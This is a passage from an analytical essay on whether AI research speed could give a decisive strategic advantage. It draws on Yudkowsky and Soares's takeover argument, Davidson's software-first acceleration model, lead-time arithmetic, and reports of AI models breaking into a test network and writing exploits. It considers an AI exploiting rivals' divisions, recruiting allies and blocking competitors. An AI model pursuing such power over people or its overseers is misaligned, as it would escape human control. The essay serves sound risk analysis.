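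Regulation slows medicine, but it applies much less to basic biology. It was not an obstacle to testing what Claude's enzymes do. Rules on human trials probably account for much of the time spent on rentosertib after 2021, and reform could shorten that time. Even without those rules, though, researchers would still need to give the drug to many patients and wait for the results.

Nobody can count progress in biology the way djbinder counted it in mathematics. Mathematicians have long kept lists of precise questions, and they agree on when one is settled. METR points out that physicists, chemists and biologists mostly judge each other's work by its quality, which no single number captures. Biology could therefore have sped up moderately this year without any statistic showing it.

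Finally, the drugs now in trials came from older AI. Insilico designed rentosertib between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, while the mathematical results come from models a few months old. A drug designed by a 2026 model could not have reached a Phase 3 trial yet, however good it was. Amodei argues that much better drugs would have shorter trials, but nobody can test this until such drugs reach patients, which is still some years away.

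## Whether speed alone could be decisive

Speed would bring a decisive strategic advantage only if whoever had it could turn quick results into something that all rivals together could not resist, before those rivals caught up. An AI could, for example, settle every open question in mathematics this year without gaining power over anyone.

### What the conquistadors had besides steel

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's advantage over people could be decisive even if the AI were far better in only one or two respects. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, they point out that groups of people have repeatedly used fairly small leads in science, technology and planning to dominate others, although the winners' brains were much like the losers'. Small advantages can also compound quickly. A mind that works thousands of times faster than ours, never sleeps and can copy itself would start with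 a much larger lead than any human group has had. It wouldn't need to be ahead in every field, because whoever has an advantage can often choose where to use it.

Their historical example is the Spanish conquistadors. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he captured Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. The Spaniards had steel, guns, horses and ships, but the Aztecs still drove them out of the city in 1520 and killed hundreds. When Cortés returned, tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other enemies of the Aztecs fought beside him, and smallpox had killed much of the city's population, including the emperor. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro had fewer than 200 men, but he arrived at the end of a civil war that had split the Inca empire.

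The small group therefore needed more than better weapons to win. It exploited its enemies' divisions and benefited from an epidemic that it neither planned nor understood. A fast AI could also look for allies, and could negotiate with thousands of people at once, but it would depend on finding rivals who were just as divided.

The Spaniards did worse where their opponents had time to copy them. The Mapuche, in what is now southern Chile, learned to ride and breed captured horses. After 1598 they destroyed the Spanish towns south of the Biobío River, and in 1641 Spain accepted the river as the border.

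### From fast thought to power

Fast thinking leads to a decisive advantage only if the AI gets results sooner, those results matter, someone can build and use what they make possible, and rivals fail to catch up in time.

How much sooner an AI can get results depends on the field. By the break-even rule, if people would spend two-thirds of a project waiting for experiments, an AI that needs as many rounds of experiments can finish at most 1.5 times as fast.

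Quick results may also be of little use. Hundreds of mathematical proofs, for example, have no known direct application yet. Choosing work that matters takes judgement, and current models lack judgement more than they lack speed. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, gave six leading models 11 tasks from their own jobs. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the best models did well at programming and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Newer models have not closed the gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither model met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

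Building things takes factories and materials. About nine-tenths of the Manhattan Project's money went on plants and on producing uranium and plutonium. Its scientists had a workable design for the uranium bomb months before they had enough uranium to fill one, so faster physicists would still have had to wait. AI developers similarly depend on chips, because every extra copy of a model needs computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

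If each of the four steps had a 70 per cent chance of success, given the ones before it, all four would succeed 24 per cent of the time. Someone who expects a decisive advantage could answer that an AI has several routes to try. With three independent routes, each with a 24 per cent chance, the chance that at least one works is 56 per cent. Real routes are unlikely to be independent, though, because a shortage of chips or an alert rival could block all of them.

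### What a four-month lead is worth

Whether rivals can catch up depends on how far behind they are and how much the leader can do in the meantime. Suppose the leader's research becomes s times as fast as before, and a rival who is L months behind gets the same speedup L months later. At the start, the leader is ahead by L months of ordinary progress. Over the next L months, the leader makes sL months of ordinary progress and the rival makes L, so the lead becomes

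L + sL − L = sL.

| Research speed | Rival 1 month behind | Rival 4 months behind | Rival 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.5 months | 6 months | 10.5 months |
| 10 times | 10 months | 40 months | 5.8 years |
| 100 times | 8.3 years | 33 years | 58 years |

A four-month lead could equal 33 years of ordinary progress, but the rival would still be only four months behind by the calendar. The leader has to use the extra results to win within those four months, or to stop the rival from following. The speedup also varies by field. In four months, an AI that thinks 100 times faster might make 33 years' worth of progress in pure mathematics but only six months' worth in a branch of biology where two-thirds of the time is spent waiting. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, 1.9 times the earlier rate, a four-month lead is worth 7.6 months.

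Between the leading companies, the measured lead is currently about zero. In late November 2026, the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic were tied at about 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*. A month earlier, Google's best model had been three points behind the top. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so three points represent

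3/14 × 12 ≈ 2.6 months.

The index can't reliably separate models this close together. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 a 90 per cent range of 155.4 to 165.8, which covers about nine months of progress at the same rate.

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and puts the gap at 93 days on 3 December. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. That gap may grow to as much as nine months, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

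Leads have also been short. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model on Epoch's index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model stayed in first place for about seven weeks. GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in 2023, but Epoch AI finds that no later model has led for much more than three months. Seven weeks of progress at ten times the normal speed would equal about 16 months of ordinary progress.

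Public scores may understate the gap, since companies have stronger models that they have not released. Parekh describes an internal OpenAI model that beats GPT-6.2 Astra at predicting text by slightly more than the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra. Competitors may also have unreleased models, so outsiders can't tell who is ahead or by how much.

### Fast rivals, repeated mistakes and practice

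The most obvious obstacle is rivals with fast AI of their own. Anyone can buy access to the leading public models, so a drug company that uses one gains no lead over a competitor that uses it too. A developer could keep its best model to itself, but it would lose sales that help pay for its chips. Parekh puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion and its computing commitments at about $895 billion. Governments are another obstacle, because they have armies and can seize data centres.

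Speed also multiplies mistakes. Suppose an AI screens drug compounds with a test that wrongly passes one bad compound in ten, always for the same reason. If it works 100 times faster, it sends 100 times as many bad compounds to the laboratory, and repeating the test won't catch them. A fast thinker can tolerate more mistakes when it discovers them immediately. A robotic hand with quick cameras and motors can keep a ball bouncing using crude corrections because it makes so many of them. In a drug trial, the correction comes years later. This objection therefore matters most in fields where waiting already limits a fast AI.

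Reed goes further and argues that an AI can't become good at most things inside a data centre, however fast it thinks. It needs practice on real problems, and thinking faster doesn't make these arrive sooner. An isolated AI would improve its test scores without knowing whether it had improved at the task itself. Reed cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the programming fixes that an automatic grader accepts. For some tasks, the necessary information doesn't exist yet. Nobody can know what millions of customers will choose until they choose it, or which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most until soldiers use them.

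He compares the situation to his experience with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He plans for weeks before each game, and his plans fail almost as soon as the other players start moving.

An AI that learned very quickly could make up for its lack of practice once it left the data centre. Reed replies that nobody could develop such a learner without a wide range of real problems to test it on. The ARC-AGI-3 results are evidence against his claim, because GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in about half as many actions as people needed. But those games give immediate feedback and have no human opponents, so the results don't settle how an AI would do in a market or a war.

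If Reed is right, the advantage goes to the developer that deploys AI in the most places, because deployment provides the missing data. Wide deployment is hard to keep secret and depends on customers' cooperation, which gives rivals and governments time to react.

### Computer security

Speed counts for more in computer security, where the target is software and an attacker or defender can often test an idea within minutes, without a physical experiment. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated company network whose design had gone through a security review and which contained no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts without human help. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about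 $50 in computing.

The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. OpenAI offers Sol at up to ten times Astra's usual output speed, but Sol would probably still have failed at that speed. The newer models seem to have won because they were more capable.

The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, so the result doesn't show what a user of the public version could do. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still took the result seriously and advised that organisations must now reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

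Defenders have fast AI too. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), disclosures of serious software flaws in June were more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. Finding a flaw helps defenders only if they fix it and the fix reaches users, which can be slow. Suppose a fix takes 14 days to reach most users, and an attacker who studies the fix needs seven days to work out how to exploit the flaw. Users who get the fix on day 14 are exposed for seven days. If AI cuts the attacker's work to half a day, they are exposed for 13.5 days. Making the attacker another 100 times faster would add less than half a day of exposure, while delivering the fix within a day would cut the total to half a day at most.

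This race is already under way. Bogaart and colleagues report that, in a controlled test by Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of Firefox from fixes that had not yet reached users. Each attack cost about $1,000. Because anyone can download GLM 5.3, no single developer controls that ability. Mantell and Stewart estimate that open-weight models are six to seven months behind the best closed models in security. That lead helps defenders if the developers of closed models give them early access.

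Speed could decide some contests in computer security, especially against organisations that are slow to update their software. Defeating every rival this way would be much harder, because targets differ, some important systems have no connection to the internet, and a victim who notices an attack can disconnect machines and restore them from backups. A government could also respond with ordinary weapons.

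### Buying laboratories, people and time

An AI company with a lead in software could spend its profits on research in slower fields. Anthropic's annualized revenue is already well over the US National Institutes of Health's annual budget of about $48 billion, although the company also has large costs. Money can pay for technicians, better instruments and many more projects at once, but it can't make cells grow faster.

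Someone with an advantage in computer security might also steal results. A thief could copy the data from a ten-year trial in an hour instead of repeating it. But this only lets the thief catch up with the victim, and the next trial takes as long as before.

Delaying rivals could bring a larger advantage. Waiting for experiments limits s but not L. If s stayed at 1.5 but the leader delayed a rival enough to widen the gap from four months to three years, the lead would be worth 54 months of ordinary progress instead of six. Governments already try to slow competitors with export controls on chips, which Ahmed lists among the pressures on Chinese developers. Slowing everyone else this way takes a great deal of political power, so a company would already need much of the advantage it was trying to gain.

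### Davidson's software-first argument

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described another route in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. He considered an AI that could do all the thinking involved in AI research, and asked how quickly its developer could then improve it without buying more chips. He estimated that better software, meaning everything except computing power, had produced about half of recent AI progress. He thought software might improve ten times as fast with abundant AI researchers.

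In his example, the chips that train such an AI could run it for 40 million steps a second. If the AI needed 1,000 steps to match one second of human work, the chips would do the work of 40,000 researchers at once, compared with the hundreds then employed at a leading company.

Training methods had been improving by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so each year the same result needed about 2.5 times less computing power. Ten years of such progress would make training 10,000 times as efficient. If the leader made all that progress in one year and the nearest rival was four months behind, the leader would be 40 months of ordinary progress ahead. The rival would then need about 20 times as much computing power as the leader to train an equally good model.

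Davidson also considered whether progress would speed up further or fade. In his illustration, one AI takes three months to write three research papers, which double its efficiency, so the same chips can run two copies. The two copies finish the next doubling in two months if it takes four papers, or four months if it takes eight. More generally, if each doubling takes f times as much work as the last, it takes f/2 times as long, so progress accelerates when f is below 2.

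If both patterns continued and a rival started four months later, then after eight months the leader would have 16 times as many copies per chip as the rival in the fast case and twice as many in the slow case. Davidson cites an Epoch AI analysis of image recognition that put f slightly below 2, but he stresses that the data were noisy and might not apply to more general AI.

He thinks the strongest objection is that AI research needs large computer experiments, which can take weeks or months. He suggests that AI researchers could test ideas on small models, stop runs early, catch errors before a run begins, and plan all of a company's experiments together. Some improvements, such as better instructions or tools for a finished model, need no large experiment. Long training runs would also slow progress, but a developer with methods 10,000 times as efficient could train for one month instead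 of three and still keep a gain of about 3,300 times. Many economists he spoke to expected bottlenecks to limit the acceleration, and on an extreme version of their view, progress could never become more than two or three times as fast.

A reader of the talk pointed to open-source developers and universities, which have far more contributors than the leading companies but have made less progress, presumably because they lack computing power. This suggests that adding researchers without adding chips brings limited gains, though the comparison is imperfect because those contributors don't work as one team and can't see the companies' private methods. METR's estimate is consistent with an acceleration, but a much smaller one than Davidson considered possible.

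Davidson's talk is about software and does not show that physical limits would ease once AI had improved. They might ease if the improved AI could design better instruments and robots, or choose experiments so well that it needed far fewer. Its owner would then have an AI that was more sample-efficient than any scientist, as well as faster.

Because building anything physical takes time, rivals could start before the leader finishes. If the new factories and laboratories take three years to build, a rival whose software takes off four months after the leader's can finish building four months after the leader. The leader would gain more than a four-month lead only if its designs were much faster to build, or if it could stop the rival during those four months. However, rivals may not know that they need to hurry. Davidson points out that companies can roughly track each other's computing power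 but can't easily see each other's progress in software.
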